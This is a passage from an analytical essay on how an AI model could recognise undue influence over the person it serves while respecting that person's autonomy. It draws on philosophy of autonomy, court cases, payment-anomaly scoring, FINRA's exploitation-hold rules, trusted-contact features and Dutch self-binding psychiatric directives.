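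An observer can tell more easily whether someone can leave than whether she joined freely. Leslie Brown, one of the five members in *Katz*, had left the group for four days to think and then gone back. All five denied being coerced and pointed out that nobody had physically restrained them. But a former member testified that the group had taught him to treat every doubt as his own failing. That belief could keep a person in the group without any restraint.

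The proposed treatment left converts less free to leave than the church had. A former member who directed the treatment centre acknowledged that deprogrammers told people they could not leave and should stay and listen. The trial judge's order also required a parent to be with each convert at all times. But the church was less honest than the people trying to rescue its members, because its recruiters had not mentioned the church or Moon until newcomers had been with the group for some time.

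Leaving a good relationship is hard too, so difficulty leaving doesn't prove manipulation. If the widower can't get out of bed without his carer, he can't easily dismiss her, however kind she is. A second carer one day a week would make him freer, and nobody would have to judge the first carer's motives. How easily the convert could leave depends on whether she has money for a bus ticket, somewhere to stay, and people outside the community who would answer the phone. Some communities consider it a religious duty to shun anyone who leaves. An assistant could note this consequence without judging the religion, but it would be judging the religion if it called the consequence excessive.

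Access to other views raises a similar problem. Kaufmann lacked it when someone was destroying his mail. Moses met alone with an independent lawyer, but he never raised the subject, so she had access only in theory. People are also entitled not to listen. The convert may not want any more of her uncle's articles about cults, and the man of 66 has probably been told often enough that he has a duty to stay married. A fair test is whether other people can still reach the principal and be alone with her if she wants to see them.

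The woman who left her partner has cut off one person and may have hidden her address from many more. But she can ring her friends, see a lawyer and spend her own money, possibly for the first time in years. An assistant that counted only lost contacts would flag her, but if it also counted the people she could now reach, it would probably recognize that her life had become less restricted.

### Endorsement on reflection

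Perhaps the principal's own considered view should decide whether an influence is undue. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept or try to change them in light of higher-order values. By this definition, a nun who obeys her abbess can be autonomous if she has thought about her obedience and wants to live that way.

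Dworkin added a condition, which he called procedural independence, that nobody has subverted the person's reflection through manipulation, hypnotic suggestion, coercive persuasion or the like. The condition is sensible, but it is circular as a test for the assistant, because to learn whether the widow is acting freely, it would already have to know whether the adviser had manipulated her thinking.

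A thought experiment in Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) shows why we can't just drop the condition. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day because she has come to value philosophy above everything else. Her colleague Beth has wider interests. Their dean, who wants more work from Beth, has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, on reflection, fully endorses her new life. Mele argues that she is still not autonomous with respect to those values, because the process bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life. If he is right, two people with identical minds today can differ in autonomy because they acquired their values differently.

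Harry Frankfurt held the opposite view, that if a person fully identifies with what moves her to act, it doesn't matter how she came to identify with it. On that view, the assistant would have no reason to ask where the widow's trust in her adviser came from, as long as it was wholehearted. Beth's case makes this hard to accept. But Frankfurt's view has one advantage for the convert and the man who comes out, since nobody could use their histories to argue them out of their new lives.

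John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) suggests a way to consider how a desire formed while leaving the judgment to the person who has it. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development when she paid attention to the process, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception and influences that inhibit reflection.

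An assistant could use part of this by telling the widower that his carer made the appointment with the solicitor, or telling the convert that the study group was a front for a church, and seeing whether they mind. The convert might be furious, or might say that she would have come anyway. Either way, the answer depends on her own values, so the assistant needs no opinion on the church. Some of Dworkin's circularity remains, because the influencer may have affected her reaction as well. But others can sometimes see obstacles to reflection such as exhaustion, sedation and the influencer's constant presence.

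Kaufmann's letter shows why these conditions matter. McNally treated it as a product of Weiss's domination, while Witmer thought it was sincere, partly because a schemer would hardly have included the remark about sex. In 1954, three years after writing it, Kaufmann met a lawyer without Weiss and discussed a will that divided most of his estate between Weiss and his nephews. He asked whether to keep the letter with the will, and he reread the letter when he signed. The conditions were not ideal, because Weiss had chosen the law firm, but Kaufmann had time, privacy and a chance to change his mind. In 1958 the same firm suggested a meeting about the new will, which cut out several friends and an invalid brother. The meeting never took place, and the signing lasted fifteen to twenty minutes. An observer with no opinion about the relationship could reasonably trust the 1954 decision more than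 the 1958 one.

Changes of mind after an intervention need the same scrutiny. Within three weeks of the trial judge's order in *Katz*, three of the five members, including Jacqueline Katz, recanted and accepted their parents' control. Barbara Underwood was the first, and the lawyers she had dismissed told the court that they could not find out whether she had changed sides freely. She may have been thinking clearly for the first time in four years, or she may have given in to new persuaders. Parents who regarded her earlier faith as a symptom could not consistently take her later statement at face value.

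### Checks that need no view of the belief or the companion

The table applies each criterion to the innocent versions of the four cases. The last column shows which part of each criterion, if any, an assistant could check without judging the new belief or companion.

| Criterion | Widower and carer | Convert | Man who comes out | Woman who leaves | Neutral check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break with past values | New will, fewer family visits | Nearly everything changes | Large, but he had hidden his wishes | Large, but the old record dates from the abuse | Comparison with records, though weak as evidence |
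| Unfair result | Depends on the worth of care and love | Depends on the worth of the faith | Depends on what he owes his family | Heavy losses, freely accepted | Hidden charges, and whether the person has enough left to live on |
| Tactics | Affection and daily contact | Guilt, long hours, group pressure | Encouragement from a new partner | Haste, secrecy, several helpers | False statements of fact, blocked messages, papers signed unread |
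| Other views | His children can see him alone | She can get letters and visits | More people to talk to honestly | One man shut out, others within reach | Whether others can reach the person in private |
| Freedom to leave | Another carer is available | She has money and somewhere to go | He can move out | She can go back | Means of leaving, and what follows a refusal |
| Endorsement on reflection | Content | Joyful | Relieved | Possibly full of doubt | Time, privacy and accurate information |

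Judging choices only by whether the person endorses them can rank a manipulated choice above a free one. A woman who has escaped her partner may miss him and wonder whether she was unfair to him, but those doubts are no reason to send her back. A victim of a skilled manipulator may have no doubts at all.

The neutral checks mostly concern deception, communication and the means of leaving. They would count heavily against Weiss for the letters and the unread papers, and against Holland for the land deal, but not against either man for being a lover. Sean would pass them unless he had lied to Pedro or kept people away from him. They would also count against a relative who did the same things, which answers part of Madoff's objection.

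Converts remain difficult to assess. A woman who enters a strict monastery may give up her money, her phone and most outside contact with a full understanding of her choice, but the checks would flag her as well as the victim of a fraudulent sect. The checks could distinguish the two cases if the monastery had used its own name, explained its rules, given her time to decide and let her leave when she asked. If a sect also did all this, calling its influence undue would require judging its teaching or way of life.

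Patient influencers would benefit from this restraint. A carer who tells no lies, blocks no calls and waits for a lonely man to grow fond of her would pass every neutral check, even if she cared only about his house. To catch her, an assistant would have to judge her motives or decide that the house was too large a gift. Judges have had the power to do both for centuries, and *Kaufmann* and *Moses* are reasons to be cautious about giving an assistant the same power.

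In the widow's case, the assistant could check a public register for the adviser's licence and compare his fees with other firms'. It could ask whether she would like to see a lawyer he did not choose, and whether she would go without him. It would also help to know what happened the last time she refused him something, but that conversation probably took place in person, where the assistant could not observe it.

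## Watching for unusual decisions instead of watching relationships

Decision monitoring looks for unusual choices, such as sudden large gifts, without observing the relationships behind them. For example, a widow's assistant can't hear what her adviser tells her in the kitchen, but she still has to ask it to move the money. The assistant could question the transfer without having read anyone's messages.

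### Scoring a choice against past choices

Suppose a retired teacher gives about $200 a year to charity and now wants to give $40,000 to a man she has known for two months. Her assistant first needs a baseline, a summary of what she normally does. Over the past ten years her yearly gifts were $150, $160, $180, $200 (four times), $220, $240 and $250, so the median is $200.

Next, the assistant works out how much her giving usually varies. Ratios are better for this than differences in dollars, because someone who gives $20,000 a year can easily give $2,000 more or less. For each year, the assistant divides the gift by the median, takes the natural logarithm and ignores the sign. The median of the ten results is 0.10, which corresponds to a variation of about 10%. If *x* is the new gift, *m* the usual gift and *d* the usual variation, then:

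departure = |ln(*x* / *m*)| / *d*

The new gift is 200 times the usual one, and ln 200 is about 5.3, so its departure is about 53. None of her past ten years has a departure above 3.

So far the method works well, but a $400 wedding present for the teacher's niece would score 7, also far outside her normal range, because her habits are so steady that even a small change scores high. The same $40,000 would score only 2.7 for a man with erratic habits, whose yearly gifts have a median of $500 but typically differ from it by a factor of five. A detector that relied on this score would flag the careful teacher over a wedding present but not the impulsive man over $40,000, although he may need the help more.

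The result also depends on what the assistant compares the gift with. If the teacher bought a car for $28,000 six years ago, $40,000 is extraordinary for a gift but fairly ordinary for a large payment. Someone exerting undue influence can exploit this by choosing what to call the payment. The widow's adviser, who wants her savings in an account he manages, can call the transfer an investment, which is common for people with savings. It is safer for the assistant to check who will control the money afterwards and whether she has ever paid that person before, both of which are in her bank records.

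### Choosing between a question and a delay

A high score shows only that a choice is unusual. Before interrupting, the assistant should consider how much the principal could lose, such as a teacher's $160,000 in savings, and whether she could get it back.

| Decision | How unusual | Share of savings | If she regrets it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 wedding present | Departure of 7 | 0.25% | She can absorb the loss | None |
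| $40,000 to a new savings account in her own name | New bank, familiar kind of decision | 25% | She can move it back | None |
| $40,000 loan to her brother, with written terms | No earlier loans | 25% | She may recover some of it | A question |
| $40,000 gift to the new acquaintance | Departure of 53 | 25% | He may have spent it | A question, then a short delay |

The assistant might ask what the money is for, when he needs it and how she would pay for care later without it. She can answer these questions without describing the friendship. The timing matters because a week's delay could do real harm if he has to pay a surgeon on Friday, but very little if there is no deadline. When the delay ends, the assistant sends the money if she still wants it to.

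A delay only helps if something useful happens in the meantime, such as the teacher talking to her brother or thinking it over. She might also spend the week with the man who wants the money.

### How US brokerage firms hold suspicious payments

Brokerage firms in the United States already do something similar, with employees making the judgement. Under FINRA's Rule 2165, a firm may hold a payment or a securities trade if it reasonably believes that someone has financially exploited the customer, is doing so, or has tried or will try to. The rule covers customers aged 65 and over, as well as younger adults if the firm reasonably believes that a mental or physical impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests.

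The first hold lasts 15 to 25 business days. The firm can add 30 more, for a maximum of 55, if it has reported the matter to a state regulator, another competent agency or a court and still believes exploitation is involved. The rule originally covered only money or securities leaving the account. The extension to trades and the extra 30 days took effect in March 2022, according to Cadwalader's *FINRA Amends Rule Protecting Seniors From Financial Exploitation* (2022).

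Rule 2165 doesn't oblige firms to hold anything. It is a safe harbour, which protects a firm from discipline under certain other FINRA rules if it follows the procedure. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 20-34* (2020) describes the main safeguards:

- The employee who handles the account can't impose a hold alone and has to take the matter to a supervisor or to the compliance or legal department.
- Within two business days, the firm has to tell the customer, anyone else authorised to use the account and the customer's trusted contact, a person named in advance to hear of such concerns.
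- The hold applies only to the suspicious payment, so a regular mortgage payment still goes out.

FINRA also warned that it would discipline a firm for using a hold to stop a customer from moving assets to a competitor. A company that supplies an AI assistant could be tempted to do the same. If a bank supplied the widow's assistant, it would lose her deposits whenever she moved her savings elsewhere, whether or not the adviser was honest. Someone outside the bank would need to check how often the assistant delayed transfers to rivals.

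The evidence that these holds work is encouraging but thin. FINRA gave four examples of losses that firms had prevented: $200,000 in a scam about a supposed CIA lawsuit, $60,000 in a romance scam, $10,000 in a lottery scam, and $50,000 that a brother-in-law was trying to get. The last is probably the closest to undue influence, and a detector that looked only for new recipients could easily have missed it. FINRA chose these cases to illustrate the rule's benefits, so we can't tell from them how many legitimate payments firms held up.

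FINRA also surveyed its member firms early in 2020, and 238 of about 3,500 replied. Of those that had placed a hold, about 53% had been unable to resolve a matter within 25 business days. Most often a state agency or a court was still considering the case, but sometimes the customer didn't reply, or didn't believe that anyone was exploiting them. Some of those customers were presumably wrong and some right, but the survey figures don't separate them or provide a false-alarm rate that a developer could use for an assistant.

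### The 2026 proposals

In January 2026 FINRA proposed letting firms extend a hold under Rule 2165 three more times, by 30 business days each, which would raise the maximum from 55 business days to 145. It also proposed a new Rule 2166, which would let a firm delay a payment or trade for up to five business days if it reasonably believed someone was defrauding a customer of any age. FINRA called this delay a "speed bump", meant to give the firm time to reach customers away from the fraudster and persuade them not to go ahead.

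FINRA had considered a ten-day delay but preferred five because of the cost of missed investments and concerns about customers' autonomy. On 13 August it asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve its rules, for ten days instead, while keeping the 145-day maximum for longer holds (FINRA, 2026). Firms and advocacy groups had pressed for the longer delay, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026). FINRA now gave more weight to the same argument it had considered earlier, that ten days would give firms longer to investigate and perhaps meet the customer in person.

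The SEC issued its notice of the filing, SR-FINRA-2026-018, on 3 September, according to the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking*. The proposal was still pending on 12 October. According to FINRA's regulatory agenda, the SEC generally has up to 240 days from publication to decide, so a decision could come as late as May 2027. At the start of December, FINRA's *Notices* included no announcement that either change had been adopted.

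Congress has passed the Financial Exploitation Prevention Act, which would give mutual funds a similar power. If they suspect exploitation, they could delay paying out an investor's money for 15 business days, and for 10 more if they still suspect it. The House passed the bill in June by 414 votes to 2, and the Senate later approved it without objection and sent it to the president, according to UA.News' *US Congress approves bill to protect older investors* and EIN Presswire's *House Passes Committee Bill to Combat Financial Fraud and Scams*.

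### Objections to long holds

The American Securities Association, a trade group, supported short delays but objected to "months-long freezes" for customers who had done nothing wrong. It considered 145 business days excessive in many cases. It suggested that firms could instead hold part of the money, restrict some trades or monitor the account more closely, according to InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* (2026). Closer monitoring would give customers back their money but take away some of their privacy.

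The conditions for the longest holds make this objection stronger. To extend a hold beyond 55 days, a firm would have to keep asking the authority about the case, receive no response, and still reasonably believe that someone was exploiting the customer. No one outside the firm would have to confirm the suspicion. A customer could therefore wait 145 business days, or 29 weeks, because an agency was short of staff. FINRA rightly argues that investigations are slow and that lost retirement savings may never be recovered. But it also concluded from its survey that firms resolve most matters within 55 days, so the extra time would help in only a minority of cases.

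The Association also objected to regulators gathering customers' personal and financial details in central databases, because a breach would expose those customers to more fraud. Developers of AI assistants should take this objection seriously. A baseline of one teacher's gifts is fairly harmless, but a company that kept baselines for millions of people would have a record of their savings, habits and usual recipients. Storing each baseline on the principal's own device would reduce the risk.

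Other critics worried more about who decides. Alexander Yon (2026), an individual investor, wrote in *Comments on Regulatory Notice 26-02 (Proposed Rule Revisions)* that firms could use the rules for "unjustified interference" under the guise of protection. NASAA (2026), the association of state and provincial securities regulators, supported FINRA's effort but asked for clear oversight requirements and guidance on what counts as a reasonable belief. An assistant would need that guidance even more than a compliance officer, because a developer has to turn "reasonable" into instructions or a number before any customer uses the assistant.

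FINRA acknowledged that holds could make customers miss investment opportunities, disrupt urgent payments and seem to intrude on customers' autonomy, but said it could not estimate how large these harms would be.

The notifications can also do harm. Suppose a woman who is leaving a controlling partner shares an investment account with him. If she withdraws money for a deposit on a flat and the firm mistakes this for fraud, proposed Rule 2166 would require it to tell everyone authorised to use the account, including him. The rule makes an exception for anyone the firm reasonably believes is involved in the fraud, but the firm may have no reason to suspect him. An assistant that copied the rule should ask her privately before telling anyone else.

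### Gradual change

A patient influencer can avoid making any request that looks unusual. Suppose the teacher's new friend never mentions $40,000. He asks for $200 towards his rent, then 5% more each month. The first increase is $10. After two years of increases, the monthly payment is $645, more than three times the original. Her payments total more than $40,000 by the fiftieth month. By the end of the fifth year she has given him about $71,000, compared with $12,000 if the payments had stayed at $200.

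Whether the assistant notices depends on how it updates the baseline. If it compares each payment with the average of the previous twelve, the baseline grows along with the payments. Every payment from the second year on is then about 35% above average, however large the payments become, so an alarm set to go off at double the average would never sound.

A fixed baseline would work better here. If the assistant compared every payment with the first, it would notice after fifteen months that the amount had doubled. But it would also be judging principals by how they used to live, so it would keep querying a man who had remarried and now shared his income with his wife, or a woman whose care cost more each year as her health declined.

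The assistant could also add up what each recipient has received and ask a question when the total reaches, say, 5% of the principal's savings. For the teacher that is $8,000, which her friend would reach with the 23rd payment. A cleaner paid $200 a month would reach it after 40 months. One mistaken question about a cleaner every few years seems acceptable, as long as the assistant remembers the answer.

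The influencers in the court cases were less patient. Clare's daily cash payments to Clark would have stood out within a week, as would the $350,000 mortgage Roussey took out for Brock. These cases may not be typical, though, since relatives and prosecutors are more likely to go to court over large, sudden losses than over a rent payment that rises gradually.

### What decision monitoring misses

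Relationship monitoring might have flagged the widow's adviser in May, when he was in her calendar four days a week. Decision monitoring would have had nothing to flag until she asked for the transfer in June, after he had spent three months persuading her. She would confirm the transfer because by then she wanted it, like Paul in Christiano's example.

Even a ten-day delay might not undo that. The FBI advises people to pause because scammers rely on urgency, and pausing works well against a stranger who phones to say he needs money tonight. But if the adviser kept up his usual visits, he would see the widow eight times in ten business days, so the delay would help only if she also talked to someone else.

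Acting late also has advantages. In May the widow had lost nothing, and many people spend a lot of time with someone new and come to no harm. An assistant that waited for the transfer would not have to judge most of those friendships. It would also see much less of other people's lives, because finding a sudden payment takes only the principal's accounts and the names of the recipients, whereas finding pressure in her messages means reading what her friends wrote about their divorces and illnesses. Even so, a payment to a clinic, a church or a divorce lawyer may reveal something the principal has told nobody.

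Some influence never produces an unusual decision. California's definition covers persuasion that makes someone refrain from acting, and that person's records look normal. An influencer might talk the teacher out of seeing a doctor, selling a house she can no longer manage, or changing an old will that favours him. After the convert has given up her savings, she makes no more large payments, and a financial baseline can't measure her long hours of unpaid work or the friends she has lost.

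Legitimate changes can cause false alarms, because they tend to produce the same unusual decisions that the detector flags. The man who comes out at 66 moves house, rewrites his will and spends money on someone new within a few months. His assistant could reasonably ask about the will once. If it asked about every restaurant and train ticket because none of them matched his habits when he was married, he would be right to turn it off. The assistant has to update his baseline after he confirms a change, but this also makes a second payment to a swindler look more normal than the first. A sensible compromise is to update quickly for small, recoverable spending and to ask again about anything that could ruin him.

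### Relationship questions only after a grave decision

The two approaches can be combined in a two-stage design. The assistant normally ignores the principal's relationships, and may ask about the people behind a decision only when the decision is grave and hard to reverse, such as giving away a quarter of her savings or signing over her home. English law already applies the first stage to banks, which must take steps to protect a borrower when a loan looks suspicious on its face.

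The earlier example of 10,000 principals, 200 of them under undue influence, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose 60% of those 200 and 10% of everyone else make a grave decision in one year. The assistant would then question 120 people under undue influence and 980 others. If it then judges them as accurately as the earlier detector (80% sensitivity, 95% specificity), the results compare with those of a single check of everyone's relationships as follows.

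| | Everyone's relationships checked once | Two-stage design |
|---|---|---|
| People whose relationships the assistant examines | 10,000 | 1,100 |
| Affected people it identifies | 160 | 96 |
| Affected people it misses | 40 | 104 |
| False alarms | 490 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 25% | 66% |

The two-stage design spares 8,900 people any questions about their relationships and cuts false alarms by 90%. But it misses more than half of the people who need help, mostly because 80 of them never make a grave decision during the year.

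The 66% is probably too high. A grave decision and an odd-looking relationship often have the same innocent cause, such as a new marriage or a move into a carer's home, so the 980 unaffected people would look more suspicious than average. If the specificity among them fell to 80%, there would be 196 false alarms, and only about a third of all alarms would be correct. That is still better than 25%, but not enough to justify blocking anyone's money for long.

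For such a design to protect privacy in practice, the developer has to define beforehand what counts as a grave decision, because an assistant that could choose its own triggers could find a reason to investigate almost anyone. The definition also has to count related payments together. Otherwise, an adviser who knew that the limit was 25% could ask for 24% and then ask for more a few months later.

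In the second stage, the assistant should begin by asking the principal questions rather than searching her messages. It could ask who first suggested the decision, who will benefit, and whether anyone without a stake in it has looked at the terms. If she declines to answer, the assistant should not treat that as evidence against her companion. It could still use the short delay, which depends only on the decision.

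An influencer can coach the principal to answer these questions, and the assistant would have no record of the relationship to check her answers against. The developer could store years of her messages and unlock them only after a grave decision, but a hacker, someone with a court order or the influencer himself might get into the archive. If the principal already keeps her old email, the assistant could ask permission to search it for one named person over one period. Recording her calls and visits just in case would still be relationship monitoring, even if the developer promised not to look at the recordings.

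Under this design, the widow's instructions to decline the invitations and block her friends' numbers would go through without comment, because she could reverse either in a minute. Her request to transfer her savings would bring a delay and questions about the adviser. If she gave the instructions in that order, the two friends most likely to help her answer those questions would already be blocked.

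## Monitoring the principal chooses in advance

The widow could have guarded against this in January, two months before she met the adviser. She could have told her assistant that if she ever moved a large part of her savings to someone new, it should let one of her two old friends know, even if the friendship had ended by then. Nobody would be imposing the monitoring on her, because she would have chosen what the assistant looked for and who heard about it. (She couldn't consent on behalf of other people whose messages the assistant read.)

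Advance arrangements differ in how easily the principal can get out of them. A trusted contact arrangement only informs somebody, and the principal can cancel it whenever she likes. A Ulysses arrangement holds her to her earlier decision even if she later objects. US brokerage firms and OpenAI offer trusted contacts, and the best-documented Ulysses arrangements come from Dutch psychiatry.

### Trusted contacts at brokerage firms

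FINRA's Rule 4512 requires a brokerage firm to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact when a customer opens an account. A question on the application form is enough, and the customer can leave it blank. The firm may then speak to the contact about possible financial exploitation, the customer's health or current address, or whether the customer has a guardian. It must tell the customer this in writing beforehand. The contact has no authority over the account and can't stop a payment. But if a firm suspected the widow's adviser, it could call the friend she had named before deciding whether to hold the transfer.

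In a 2024 investor survey that FINRA cites, 42% said they had named a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021, and 53% said they had not. About half of those who had not were willing to, so adoption could reach roughly two-thirds if firms persuaded everyone who was willing. In January 2026, FINRA proposed letting firms use the more familiar term "emergency contact" and letting customers choose one contact for all their present and future accounts.

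The state regulators' association, NASAA, was wary of both ideas. It thought customers might expect an emergency contact to be told about a heart attack rather than an unusual payment, and might want different people for the two roles. NASAA also suggested that firms ask customers at least once a year whether their choice still stands. Firms' routine letters for updating customer records can be three years apart, much longer than the three months the widow's adviser needed.

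NASAA also wanted firms to verify that they were talking to the right person before disclosing anything, and to consider a second contact in case the first was compromised. The current rule does little to guard against a compromised contact. According to FINRA's guidance, any adult can be a trusted contact, including someone who shares the account or holds a power of attorney, so Roussey could have named Brock. The firm doesn't even have to check the contact's age. It can withhold notice of a hold from the contact while it investigates, but only if it already reasonably suspects them.

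According to FINRA's guidance, some brokerage firms' account agreements let them contact a relative, or a person "reasonably associated" with the customer, if the customer has no trusted contact on file. Some state laws have similar provisions. A firm could therefore call a customer's family even if she named nobody because she distrusted them. If an assistant's monitoring is supposed to rest on the principal's choice, the developer should treat a refusal to name anyone as a choice too.

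### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

In May 2026 OpenAI began offering ChatGPT users something similar. The feature covers self-harm only, so it would not alert anyone to undue influence. But it is a real example of an AI service that looks for a danger the user has agreed to in advance and tells a person the user has picked. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the steps:

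1. An adult user names one other adult in the settings.
2. That person gets an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline, the user can ask someone else.
3. Automated systems look for conversations about self-harm that suggest a serious safety concern.
4. When they find one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
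5. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this within an hour.
6. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in. It includes no transcript or details of the chat.
7. The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

The short message protects the user's privacy from the contact, but not from OpenAI's reviewers. OpenAI's announcement quotes praise from the head of the American Psychological Association, which OpenAI had consulted on the design. That is some reason to think the idea is sensible, but OpenAI concedes that a notice may not always reflect what someone is going through, and the announcement gives no error rate, number of users or results.

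The warning in step 4 would work badly if a developer copied it for undue influence. Someone thinking about self-harm may respond to it by ringing the contact, which is the best outcome. But the widow might read it aloud to the adviser, who could suggest that she remove her friend from the settings. Human review would also help less. A person's own words are often good evidence that they are in danger of self-harm, but the widow's messages would show a contented woman with a helpful adviser. Like the assistant, a reviewer couldn't hear what he had said in the kitchen.

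The principal's consent doesn't make a detector more accurate. Suppose 42% of the 10,000 principals in the earlier example named a contact, and undue influence was as common among them as among the rest. The assistant would correctly notify the contacts of 67 people and wrongly notify those of 206, so about three-quarters of the notices would still be false. The mistakes would be easier to defend, because those 206 people had asked for the service. But 133 of the 200 people under undue influence would get no help from the service, mostly because they had never named a contact.

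### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his pleas to be untied. Some people with bipolar disorder want a similar arrangement with their doctors. While they are well, they sign a self-binding directive, in which they consent to treatment in a future crisis and tell their doctors to overrule any refusal they make then. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* defines these as directives that people cannot revoke in the circumstances for which they wrote them.

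The Netherlands has had legally enforceable directives since 2008. The original rules appeared in the official gazette as Staatsblad's *Wet van 20 november 2006 tot wijziging van de Wet bijzondere opnemingen* (2006), and they worked as follows:

1. A patient aged 16 or over and a hospital psychiatrist wrote down when the hospital should admit the patient, what treatment it should give and for how long, up to six weeks.
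2. A psychiatrist who was not treating the patient certified that the patient understood the directive, and that the treatment could restore the patient's ability to judge their own interests.
3. At least one person of the patient's choice received a copy.
4. If the circumstances arose and the patient refused treatment, either the treating psychiatrist or the chosen person could ask a prosecutor to go to court. They needed a new statement from a psychiatrist who was not treating the patient, and the judge had five days to decide.
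5. The hospital had to discharge the patient as soon as they could reasonably judge their own interests again, or when the agreed period ended.

The directive lasted a year and was renewable. A patient could revoke it sooner, though not immediately, by getting either the agreement of the psychiatrist who had signed it or a new certificate from an independent psychiatrist.

A new law replaced these rules in 2020. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) reports that the law still requires an assessment of the patient's capacity at the start and a judge's approval before anyone enforces the directive. Revoking a directive is also still as demanding as making one. Gloeckler and colleagues contrast this with Germany, where people mostly use advance directives to refuse treatment and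 can revoke them without formalities. They think the difference makes sense because a German patient who revokes a refusal is only agreeing to accept care. An assistant could follow the same principle by letting its principal add protection immediately but making her wait before removing it.

### Support for self-binding and its use

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed an online survey sent out by a British charity. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed it, 77% thought self-binding was a good idea, 13% were undecided and 10% were against. Among the supporters who gave reasons, 89% said that illness distorted their thinking. Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 26 said that their thinking when unwell was still valid. One opponent enjoyed being manic and felt that it moved life on in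 important ways.

True support may be lower. Only 5.61% of the people on the charity's mailing list completed the survey, and the question began with the statement that some people thought self-binding was a good idea. Four participants worried about undue influence. One asked, "How do you know someone else has not befriended that person for financial gain?"

According to *Why have I not been told about this?*, which draws on the same survey, people who had received compulsory treatment and people who trusted mental health services were more interested in self-binding. People with bipolar disorder can often describe how their last crisis began, but the widow has no such experience to draw on. In January she could only guess what sort of person might take advantage of her, and she would probably not have imagined someone she liked.

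Very few Dutch patients have made a self-binding directive, even though the law has allowed it for years. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven patients who had one, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Most were positive about directives, as expected of people who had chosen to use them. Some patients felt they had kept some control over their lives, and the policy expert knew of people who had continued treatment voluntarily just because the directive existed.

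The interviews also describe several failures. One patient's directive asked for medication immediately, but the hospital ward didn't hear of the directive for a week. In another case, everyone including the court agreed that treatment had to start, but the authorisation took longer than the three days it should have. A third patient's sister rang to say that something was wrong, and staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and she was fine. The sister had seen it happen before, and within a few weeks it was clear that she was right. A trusted contact may notice things that a professional or an assistant would miss.

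According to Ruhr University Bochum (2023), the wider research team behind these interviews found that the benefits clearly outweighed the risks. The team based this finding on published arguments and interviews, not on a comparison of how people fared with and without a directive.

Safeguards are part of the reason so few people use directives. *Choosing to limit choice* (2012) warned that too many detailed rules could leave patients with less power. Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, like the idea that compulsory care can restore a person's autonomy, but report that the 2020 law has become an administrative burden and that critics call it a "bureaucratic monster". If the widow had to see two psychiatrists before her assistant could warn a friend, she would probably never set up the arrangement.

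Gambling self-exclusion binds people with much less procedure. A gambler asks a casino or betting site to turn them away, usually for a minimum period during which they can't lift the ban. Staff only have to recognise the gambler, not judge whether today's wish to bet is a considered one. This works because the ban covers a single activity, and someone who has recovered loses little by waiting. A similar ban on large payments to new people would do the widow much more harm, since it could stop her buying a house.

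### If the widow can cancel, so can the adviser

Suppose the widow's arrangement is as easy to cancel as OpenAI's. The adviser tells her it is insulting to have a machine report on her to her friends, and she cancels the arrangement. The assistant receives a clear instruction from its principal. The arrangement would protect her from strangers and clumsy influencers, but not from anyone whose advice she trusted.

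Suppose she can't cancel the monitoring. Two years later she marries a decent man, moves most of her savings into their joint account, and finds that her assistant is still telling a friend about it, possibly one she now has good reason to avoid. Her earlier choice would subject her marriage to supervision she couldn't refuse.

Psychiatric directives partly avoid this dilemma because doctors can examine whether the patient has lost the capacity to decide. Patients also usually recover that capacity, and the directive then stops applying. The widow would pass a capacity test in June, as Roussey did when the caseworker tested him. Only the adviser's influence might disqualify her decision to cancel, and the arrangement was supposed to help someone discover that influence.

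A fixed waiting period for everyone who cancels is fairer than letting the assistant refuse a cancellation only when it suspects undue influence, because the waiting period doesn't depend on the assistant's judgment of anyone's relationships. With the detector in the earlier example, about three out of four people whose cancellation the assistant refused would have been acting freely.

### Whether an earlier self has any authority

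Even a short wait gives the widow's January decision some power over her in June, and philosophers disagree about whether an earlier self has such authority. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a case very like hers. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears he will lose those ideals as he ages, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her, but in middle age he asks her to consent.

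Parfit thought that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and values, and that it comes in degrees. If the middle-aged man has little in common with the young one, his wife might reasonably feel that she made her promise to someone else, and that the man in front of her can't release her from it.

The same view can also be used to argue against letting people bind their later selves. If the older man is almost a different person, then the younger one had little right to give away the older man's land. The law professor Rebecca Dresser used Parfit's ideas to question advance directives for people with severe dementia. She asked why the instructions of someone who has in effect gone should govern the patient who remains. A common reply is that if people became someone else whenever they changed, nobody would have to repay old debts,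 and society could hardly function.

None of this helps much with the widow. January and June are only five months apart, and she has the same memories and most of the same tastes in both. She is the same person, and either she changed her mind on her own or somebody persuaded her to.

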